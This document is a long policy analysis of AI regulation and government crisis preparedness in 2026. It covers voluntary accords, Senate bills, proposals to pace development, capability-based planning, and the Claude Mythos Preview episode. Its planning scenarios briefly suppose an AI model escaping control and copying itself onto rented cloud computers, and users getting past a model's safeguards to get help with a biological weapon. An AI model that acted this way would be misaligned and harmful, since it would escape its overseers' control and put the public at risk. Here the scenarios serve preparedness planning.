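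Trump's AI accord carries no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Without a penalty, even good detection will not deter violations. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Leaders from Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

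The design has weaknesses that a penalty would not fix. Business Standard notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, so each company can look for an auditor it likes. The auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company whose controls are intended to do little could pass. No layer guarantees testers a minimum amount of time with a model before release, and that time is what competition is most likely to cut.

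The accord still does some good. Directors who have received an auditor's report will find it hard to claim later that they knew nothing. The signatories have also agreed in writing that making these steps law may make sense, and a legislator could quote that back to them.

### The bill that one senator blocked

Earlier on the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different, stricter bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. There was no vote, so nobody knows how much support the bill had.

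According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, compared with 30 days under June's voluntary scheme. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

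Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would really regulate themselves if it lowered their value. Cruz replied that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. He said he wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

Cruz has been negotiating an alternative with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters, they discussed letting the government send its own auditors to test products and involving federal courts when it wants to block a release. Judges would make it harder for an agency to favour one company over another, but they would need time to rule on technical evidence. If a review takes most of a 45-day window and the model can go on sale when the window closes, a court might have only days to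 decide, unless the law kept the model off the market until the court ruled.

### Proposals to slow development

Requiring tests before release would not slow a developer's internal work. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found evidence for the letter's claim that companies are getting closer to fully automating AI research. It considered the claims about the risks and the remedy harder to test, and "pacing" too vague to act on.

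In the institute's own version, the government would first define thresholds beyond which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to making AI safer or spreading existing AI more widely. The institute wants careful analysis before the thresholds are set and has not proposed numbers. Anthropic had trouble telling a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2, which suggests how hard it will be to choose a number that anyone can measure.

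The institute also gives five criteria for anything governments do in the meantime, which Fist, Khan and colleagues summarise in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Measures should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides if the danger proves unlikely. They should not put cautious companies or countries at a systematic disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Many of the institute's recommended measures would build knowledge and tools, including better technology for checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

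On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more specific plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which offers principles for a federal law. Under these principles, as listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would assess risks before training a powerful model or using it internally. Models would undergo independent tests, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators inside companies would have access like an employee's, and a company would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. There would also be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor.

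Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the wait to itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a simple calculation shows why. Staff can keep using the previous model during the wait, so if the new model would make research k times as fast, a wait of W days sets the company back by W × (1 − 1/k) days.

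| How much faster the new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Developers lose little by waiting to build a model's successor while each model is a modest improvement, but they lose a lot when a model would sharply speed up research, which is also when people most need time to study it. Customers could in principle use the model during the wait.

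Enforcing the wait would be difficult. Outsiders cannot see which model wrote a piece of research code, so the rule depends on the evaluators inside the company. A developer might also produce ten small improvements, none large enough to trigger a wait, so the law would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and doubts that setting a good example justifies adding to the race.

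### Regulatory capture and queues

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, makes the opposite complaint. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. By August 2026 he was calling government testing before release a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver licensing offices known for their queues, and predicting that China would win while American models waited in line. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks.

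Others also suspect Anthropic's motives but don't share Sacks's conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone. Hot Air, a partisan site, alleges that many of the likely auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

Companies that ask for regulation may well expect to profit from it, but the regulation can still be good. A rule requiring every developer to undergo outside testing, for example, could benefit both the public and Anthropic. Officials should look at who writes the tests, who chooses the testers and whether the leading company can meet a requirement much more cheaply than others. Warner's July bill would sensibly require members of its proposed board to disclose their financial ties publicly and stay out of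 decisions that would benefit their employers.

The queue is a more practical worry. Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. If six developers each submitted a model every two months, the government would receive 36 a year, and with 45-day reviews it would have four or five in progress at any time. A body with enough staff to review only two at once would fall further behind every month. Whether Sacks is right about the queue therefore depends largely on funding. The Institute for Progress recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. A short automatic check for minor updates would also help, provided the government decides which updates are minor.

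### Smaller firms and empty tests

Testing costs weigh more on small companies. A $10 million testing programme costs 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. Small firms may also have less say in the rules. In August, the White House discussed its voluntary framework with the largest companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy.

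Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small firms or scaling down their duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources, and companies that only use other developers' models would have the lightest duties (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a new company can train a powerful model before it earns much. New firms may also be more likely to cut corners, as New York's new garages gave in to competition far more readily than established ones. It would be safer to base the duty to test on what a model can do and to subsidise the cost for small developers. Warner's July bill includes a subsidised test facility at the National Security Agency.

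A required test can also become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that do not exist. Experts have not agreed on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, or even whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The framework left CAISI to work out methods later with the companies it would evaluate. The institute also notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents must be reported.

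This objection is strong against a law that fixes one set of tests, because developers would learn to pass them and the tests would become outdated as models improved. It is weaker if the law guarantees government testers access to models and time to test them, and lets the testers choose what to run. They could keep some tasks secret, change them between models and publish how many attempts they made, though they would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

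### Rivals abroad

Opponents of regulation mention China more than anything else. According to KIOS's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that developers could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its "edge to China". His claim that developers could slow down voluntarily overlooks the competition between American companies, which is why several of their leaders have asked for a common rule.

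Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but reviews before release would use up little of it. A 45-day review delays each model's release by up to 45 days, and these delays do not add up because the developer can work on the next model in the meantime. China's developers could gain some customers during those weeks without catching up in research.

Requiring developers to wait before using new models for research is different, because the lost time accumulates from one model to the next. Suppose an American developer is nine months ahead of a Chinese rival that keeps the same pace but never waits. If each new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, a 90-day wait takes 18 days off the lead per model, and the lead lasts for 15 models. If each makes research 10 times as fast, the wait takes off 81 days, and the lead is gone by the fourth model. Without an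 agreement or some other way to slow the rival, the rule would become hardest to keep when it mattered most. Amodei's proposal lets an agency extend the wait, and a law could also let the agency shorten it if there was evidence that a foreign rival was close.

The Institute for Progress would first lengthen the US lead over China, with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of model weights. It also wants the United States to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid advances and prepare ways to verify them. These aims may conflict, since China has less reason to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold it back. But a larger lead also gives Washington more to offer. American industry is also divided. Parekh (2026), in a December issue of the newsletter *AI*, says Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were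 on opposite sides over China and open models all year.

Open-weight models weaken every policy that works by delaying releases, because no American agency can make a Chinese company wait before it publishes a model's weights. A strict American rule could even push some customers towards such models. However, open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. Testing American models can therefore show what capabilities will soon be free to download, which makes it useful even if no Chinese developer tests its own models.

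### What the new Congress could change

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has called for immediate action to slow AI down. The party will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Getting bills to a vote was a large obstacle in 2026, when eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee by the end of July but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Committees can also demand documents and testimony from developers without a new law or the president's signature.

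Passing a law will be harder. Trump said in September that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which suggested he would not sign new rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to pass at all. Any law will therefore need Republican support, and Republicans are likely to ask for something in return.

Developers will probably ask for federal law to override state AI laws. The House package that includes the FRONTIER Act would, for three years, override state rules on how companies build models. In exchange, developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The commerce secretary could also restrict a company's development work if there were an "imminent catastrophic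 risk". California has no such power, so the exchange could leave governments better prepared if federal officials enforce the law and pass warnings on to the states.

Developers' positions leave room for a deal. In June, OpenAI was recommending mandatory review of models and asking Congress to build on state laws instead of overriding them, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Amodei also opposes a broad override. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Congress could start by writing the accord's four layers into law, but companies have accepted those partly because they cost little. To change what a developer gains by skipping a test, legislators would have to add auditors that the developer does not choose, guaranteed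 time for testing and a fine that grows with the company's revenue.

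## Deciding what a government must be able to do

A new federal law could take years, and the next sudden advance in AI may come sooner, so officials have to decide now which response capabilities to build. A response capability is something a government can do in a crisis, stated as an action on a target, such as restricting access to a model. No government can afford every capability it might need. Officials can rank the risks by likelihood and harm and prepare for those at the top, or they can imagine many different crises and look for capabilities that would help in most of them.

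### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

From 2005 until just before COVID-19, British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, quotes their 2018 briefing for a new health secretary, which put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% each year and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. The 2014 and 2019 assessments put the worst case for any other new infectious disease at 200 deaths.

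Multiplying likelihood by harm gives 22,500 expected deaths a year from flu. Even if officials had thought an outbreak of some other new disease was certain every year, it would have added only 200 deaths a year, less than a hundredth of the flu figure. The arithmetic was right, but the figure of 200 was far too low because officials had based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003 and never assessed a coronavirus that could spread as widely as flu.

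The choice of scenario also limited what the government could do. Officials assumed that half the population would fall ill in a flu pandemic, so they planned to cope with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to stopping the spread. They had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people on a large scale. When COVID-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

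Katharine Hammond, who ran the civil emergencies unit at the time, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that the unit lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that surprises happen and that flu remains the greatest pandemic risk, but thinks a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease. She proposes planning for a range of scenarios and giving likelihood less weight.

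AI risks are even harder to rank. The 3% for flu came from counting three pandemics in the twentieth century, and there are no past AI catastrophes to count. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that British officials still leave emerging risks out of the national assessment if they are more than two years away or very unlikely. The public risk register lists AI as a long-running problem rather than a possible emergency. Likelihood is a poor way to choose which AI crisis to prepare for, though a finance ministry dividing money between floods and AI still needs a rough estimate of how likely each is.

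### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, a method that armed forces and disaster agencies already use. They start with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three questions, each with two possible answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. This gives eight combinations of answers, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each one. If several fit, they keep the most severe.

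This procedure is meant to produce varied scenarios, because a lopsided set leads to unbalanced capabilities. American planners had this problem in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

The researchers then list capabilities, each as an action and a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, means cutting off a model that people are using. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

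1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
3. Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

If the first answer is no, the rater stops there. Otherwise the rater also scores effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Side effects range from only money and effort to severe harm, which lasts for years afterwards or falls on people who faced little of the danger. Raters write down their reasons before scoring. They also specify when the government acts, because cutting off a model works better before it has spread.

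Finally, officials choose a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. A "decisive" rule has the same limit on side effects but requires a 3 for effectiveness. The invented example below has three capabilities and three scenarios. The first number in each cell is the effectiveness score, and the second is the side effects score.

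| Response capability | A closed model on sale can break into company networks | Criminals get past a closed model's safeguards for help with a biological weapon | An unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the organisations at risk | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Restrict access to the model | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Shut down the computers running it | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |

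Shutting down the computers has severe side effects in the first two scenarios because hospitals and banks use the same data centres. In the third, the cloud company can switch off a few rented machines.

Under the no-regret rule, warning ranks first because it passes in all three scenarios, while restricting access passes in two and shutting down in one. Under the decisive rule, restricting access ranks first because it passes in two scenarios, while shutting down passes in one and warning in none. A cautious government would start with warnings, and one that wanted to be able to stop a crisis would start with the power to restrict access.

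Officials can use the second yes-or-no question to decide where to spend money in advance. They could probably improvise a basic warning in a few days, but not a legal power to restrict access. That power may therefore deserve attention first, even from a government that prefers the no-regret rule.

The example also shows that whoever chooses the scenarios in effect decides how much each kind of danger counts, so the method is not neutral even though it leaves out probabilities. If someone added two more scenarios like the third, shutting down would pass the decisive rule in three of five scenarios and overtake restricting access, which would still pass in two.

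### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method with a library of 28 scenarios (29 by another count in the same paper). They rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so themselves, without a panel of outside experts. A full matrix would have 1,820 cells, each with up to five judgments. Officials should treat the results as illustrations, as Mengesha and colleagues do.

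In the pilot, a government usually could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities. The gap between what a government needed in a crisis and what it could improvise was wider for loss of control (62%) than for cyberattacks (36%) or biological attacks (38%), probably because governments already have agencies that deal with hacking and disease.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government that builds only half of them may gain very little. Even if a government builds all 12 and each has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only 54%, assuming their failures are independent.

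Most decision rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If a larger study confirmed this, officials could start work before they agreed on a rule. But some of the similarity is built in, because every rule requires at least partial effectiveness. Counting scenarios also favours broadly defined capabilities. Mobilising institutions would help in almost any emergency, but an official would learn little from the phrase about what to buy. Mobilising institutions passed the decisive rule in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model passed in 32%.

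Each effectiveness score is a small forecast about something no government has tried, so the method reduces the need for prediction but does not remove it. The matrix also does not show officials which capabilities their own government already has or when to pay for the others. It is most useful for finding gaps, and a government could start with a dozen capabilities and a few outside experts.

### Which gaps have closed

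An earlier study of American readiness, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), worked through three crises: an AI system escapes control, someone steals a model's weights, and users get past safeguards to make a biological weapon. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, looks instead at broad functions: how well the government can notice new risks, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. The two studies found many of the same gaps.

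| Gap | Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | CNAS, November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what developers have built | Regular interviews and resident inspectors | More information from developers, and a plan for compulsory testing | Partly closed: five companies have testing agreements with CAISI, all voluntary |
| Hearing from employees | A hotline staffed by AI security experts | Stronger protection for whistleblowers | Partly closed: California protects some safety staff |
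| Knowing who is in charge | An emergency unit and clearer duties for each agency | CAISI as the lead agency on AI risks | Unclear: CAISI and the National Security Agency both have a role in testing |
| Having plans ready | Plans for specific scenarios, with drills | Contingency plans and joint exercises | Largely open |

Visible progress has mostly been in finding out about dangers, and much less in acting on them. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues still knew of no work that linked a wide range of AI crises to the capabilities each would require. Even the information is incomplete, and the United States still has no federal system for reporting incidents. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) suggests that Congress create one, and blames recent testing accidents on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented.

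Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have planned in more depth for loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes several of their studies from 2025. One sets out how organisations should prepare and coordinate, another outlines the institutions a response would need, and a third examines last resorts such as shutting down the internet. These plans help with the kind of crisis governments are least able to improvise for, but a government that adopted only them would be preparing for one kind of crisis, as Britain did with flu.

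*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Europe is underprepared for AI that matches people at most cognitive work. It recommends that the president of the European Commission order a preparedness report, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. Such a report could give scattered policies a common direction, but it would not give anyone the ability to act. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so its governments could shut down few of the computers that a dangerous model might run on. To shut down the rest, they would need agreements with the countries that host them.

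China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A guide issued that September defines four levels of severity and divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Chinese rules require companies to assess their services before release, but mostly for harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues would also require companies to test for catastrophic risks and adopt safety frameworks with if-then commitments. These additions would strengthen prevention and monitoring, but leave open what officials would do once a crisis had begun.

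### Finding experts in days

Almost every response capability depends on people who can judge, for instance, whether a developer has contained a model. In the United States, most of these people work outside government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that even the faster routes into federal service routinely take three to six months. In the earlier example of a 40-day testing window, the government had 28 days between the developer's report and the release. An expert whose hiring began on the day of the report would start work two to five months after the release.

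Each of the faster routes has a flaw. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff and share the cost with their employer, but it cannot borrow them from a for-profit company, which rules out the developers. An agency can appoint company staff as experts or consultants, but those appointees cannot do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work but no cost-sharing, so a well-paid engineer might have to accept a large pay cut.

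Security clearances take even longer. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive material can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get the clearances that many crises would require, and past drug use can disqualify an applicant. Experts who own shares in an AI company may have a conflict of interest, and not many would sell their shares for a few weeks of government work.

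The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. A cheaper option is to pay contractors a retainer so that they can start at once. The institute favours temporary experts partly because hundreds of permanent specialists would cost too much, and partly because people working at the frontier have the most current knowledge.

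Only some of a reserve's members would be available in a crisis. Developers would need their own experts at the same time, and an employee of the company under investigation, or of its main rival, could not give neutral advice. If a reserve has 200 members, employers release half of them, and a quarter of those released have a conflict of interest, the government gets 75 advisers. It could raise that number by recruiting more heavily from universities and non-profit organisations. It would also need enough permanent staff to give reservists useful work and to notice when their advice was wrong.

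### Whether governments should use more AI themselves

Governments could do more with the staff they have by using AI. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US government was adopting it too slowly. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, although that figure is now old. An agency without good AI tools may be unable to follow fast-moving events or supervise companies that have such tools. It may also rush to adopt AI during a crisis, when it has the least time to test it.

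Faster adoption has its own dangers. Whoever supplies or controls an agency's AI could influence the agency's decisions or gain access to sensitive data. A system might fail because it isn't reliable enough for its job, and rival countries might speed up their programmes in response. Vaintrob therefore rejects both "faster" and "slower" as general policies. An agency could buy vetted systems more quickly and start with low-risk tasks, but test much more carefully before using AI for anything critical.

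An agency that relies on one developer's model to analyse a crisis cannot easily restrict that model if it caused the crisis. Before depending on any model in an emergency, the agency should have a second supplier, or staff who can still do the work without AI. Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow if it had to adopt AI in a rush. A reserve corps could include these teams.

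### The case for general resilience

Some researchers would put less effort into controlling AI models and more into making society harder to damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want other defences besides making models behave as intended, and they call resilience the most neglected. They also think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does, which would give society time to adapt.

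The idea predates the current models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that governments, which had concentrated on how companies develop and release AI, should also help society adapt to it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that many resilience measures don't require extraordinary powers over what companies may release.

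Resilience fits with capability-based planning because both are useful when nobody knows which crisis is coming. Better-protected networks would help against a criminal with a stolen model, a model that escapes during a test, or a hacker who uses no AI. Such measures should rank high under a no-regret rule.

Governments neglect preparation even when it costs little. According to *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended better preparation for pandemics since 2009, and governments never carried out most of their recommendations. A 2019 report put the cost for most countries at $1 to $2 per person a year. The likely reason is that voters reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation.

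The argument is weaker where it relies on slow organisational change. Slow adoption could hold back defenders more than attackers, because a hospital may take months to repair its software while a criminal can use a new model on the day of its release. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected papers that AI agents had written. If AI gains that ability quickly, society will have less time to adapt than they expect. General resilience measures also cannot switch off a model that is copying itself across rented computers, so governments still need some capabilities aimed at the models.

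Gruetzemacher offers a way to combine the two approaches. Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown of computers or networks if essential services can survive it. If hospitals and banks in the invented matrix had backup systems that reduced the side effects of a shutdown from 3 to 2, shutting down the computers would pass both rules in all three scenarios and rank first under the decisive rule.

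### What to do first

A government with little money and no settled view of which crisis is most likely could take these measures in order, starting with those that are cheap and useful in most crises:

1. **Decide who leads.** Name one agency for each kind of crisis, and an official and a deputy within it. Mengesha and colleagues expect this to cost almost nothing extra.
2. **Build the contacts.** Find out who would take part in a response at developers, cloud companies, allied governments and regulators, and make sure they know one another. Governments built such networks only after the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 had begun.
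3. **Line up the experts.** List the specialists already in government with their clearances, then put outside experts on retainer and start clearing them.
4. **Prepare quick cut-offs.** Agree with developers and cloud companies how to stop a model automatically and restart it safely, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Gruetzemacher thinks this can begin now at low political cost.
5. **Protect essential services.** Repair exposed systems and build backups for hospitals, power and payments. This costs the most and takes the longest, so it should start early even though it comes last. It works even if no developer gives any warning.

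Officials also need to know whether their existing plans would work. It is a bad sign when nobody can produce a plan that everyone cites. From 2008 to 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly mentioned a national plan for SARS. When the COVID-19 inquiry asked for it, it received only interim plans from individual health agencies, and the inquiry's chair, Hallett, was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

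A readiness score that improves without new evidence is also suspect. Before COVID-19, the Welsh Government recorded that it had become better able to limit the effects of a pandemic. Its most senior official later conceded that such entries "probably gave some inappropriate assurance". Northern Ireland's health department was more honest. It warned in its 2018–2019 risk register that poor planning might leave the health service unable to respond to an emergency, but it did too little about the problem because it lacked resources.

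Plans also go out of date. American agencies kept using planning scenarios from the mid-2000s long after the threats had changed. A plan should have a date for its next revision and a list of events that would bring that date forward. An official can check the rest of the plan by phoning the person named in it outside office hours and asking whom they would call at each developer and what they have the authority to order.

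## Acting in the first days after a capability jump

After a report of a sudden advance in AI, a government must make six decisions, roughly in the order below. It may have to limit access before it finishes checking the report.

| Decision | Main choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | Trust the developer, or wait for an independent test | A false alarm, or days of lost warning |
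| Choose whom to tell | A few large organisations, or everyone at risk | Exposed organisations hear too late, or attackers hear too |
| Limit access | Ask the developer, or order it | A refusal, or an order that also cuts off defenders |
| Protect exposed systems | Start with the most important, or with the quickest to repair | Many easy targets stay open, or hospitals and power grids do |
| Tell the public | Explain the danger, or only give instructions | Help for attackers, or confusion |
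| Review | Set an end date at the start, or decide later | Lifting a restriction too soon, or keeping it after the danger has passed |

One test is rarely enough to confirm a reported jump in capability. Suppose that one reported jump in ten is real, and that a quick test gives a positive result for 90% of real jumps but also for 20% of false ones. After one positive result, the chance that the jump is real is only one in three. If a second, independent test is also positive, the chance rises to 69%. A government could take easy, reversible steps after the first positive result, such as phoning the operators of exposed systems, and wait for the second before taking drastic ones.

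Warning more organisations about an attack protects more systems but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 33% with 40 organisations and 98% with 400. A government that has to warn thousands should therefore assume that attackers will hear the warning too, and tell people how to protect themselves without explaining how the attack works.

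### Claude Mythos Preview

The US government faced most of these decisions in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to turn software flaws into working attacks was probably several months ahead of the trend.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Axios reports that Anthropic is privately warning senior officials about the unreleased model |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and restricts it to partners in Project Glasswing; the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair warn bank chiefs |
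| 10 April | The press reports the meeting; the Bank of Canada meets Canadian banks |
| 14 April | Bloomberg reports that the Treasury wants access to the model |
| 3 June | Senator Elizabeth Warren questions the Treasury's response |
| Second week of June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts access, and Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
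| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported a March warning that the model made large cyberattacks much more likely that year. By then, Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic post about the model, so information about it was public before most defenders had received any official notice.

Anthropic itself decided who could use the model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before other developers had similar models. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* puts the number at about 40 technology companies. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". But the government used no legal power, and a developer less willing to wait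 could have released the model immediately.

On 7 April the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that many of them were already in Washington for an industry meeting. That let officials gather them quickly, but who happens to be in town is a poor basis for choosing whom to warn. The chief executive of JPMorgan, the only bank that Anthropic named as a Glasswing partner, could not come. As far as the public knows, the five banks that were warned did not have access to the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

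### Who was left out

Glasswing's known members were mostly large technology companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that the programme seemed to exclude Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make the equipment that controls power grids, water plants and factories. Many volunteers who maintain open-source software also lacked the money to run such a model, though millions of products depend on their work. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing members. The institute proposes a separate programme like Glasswing for industrial equipment, which the national laboratories would run with AI developers and equipment manufacturers.

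Finding flaws also helps only if someone installs the fixes. In a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed them monthly or more often. The average time from the publication of a flaw to its use in an attack fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours in April 2026, according to one count that the institute cites. The 20-hour figure is probably too low, because slower attacks on recently published flaws had not yet happened when the count ended.

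Suppose an organisation installs repairs every R days, and a flaw becomes public at a random point in that cycle. A repair is available the same day, and attackers need e days before they can exploit the flaw. If e is less than R, attackers can use the flaw for an average of (R − e)² ÷ (2R) days before the organisation repairs it.

| Repair cycle | Attackers need 23 days | Attackers need 20 hours |
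|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.8 days | 14 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 44 days |

Installing software fixes monthly used to be nearly fast enough, but it now leaves a gap of two weeks. A warning to a hospital or water company should therefore come with help to install fixes quickly, or to disconnect systems that cannot wait for them.

### Criticism of the April meeting

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve did not publish what they had told the banks. Ovais Rehman Shah argues in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that this left the banks legally exposed. If hackers later broke into a bank, its shareholders could claim that the directors had ignored a warning or that the bank had failed to tell investors about a serious risk, and neither side could show what the warning had been.

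Shah wants regulators to publish in advance the conditions for calling such a meeting and the kinds of institution that must attend, including some in energy and healthcare. After the meeting, regulators would send a written summary to everyone who attended, and each organisation's board would have to consider it and record its response. Regulators may prefer not to create a record, because lawyers could demand it later and it might limit what regulators can do next time. But the summary could stay confidential under existing banking rules, and regulators could use it to give the same warning to an organisation that had missed the meeting. Urgency is a weak reason to skip a one-page summary, since writing it would take only an hour or two.

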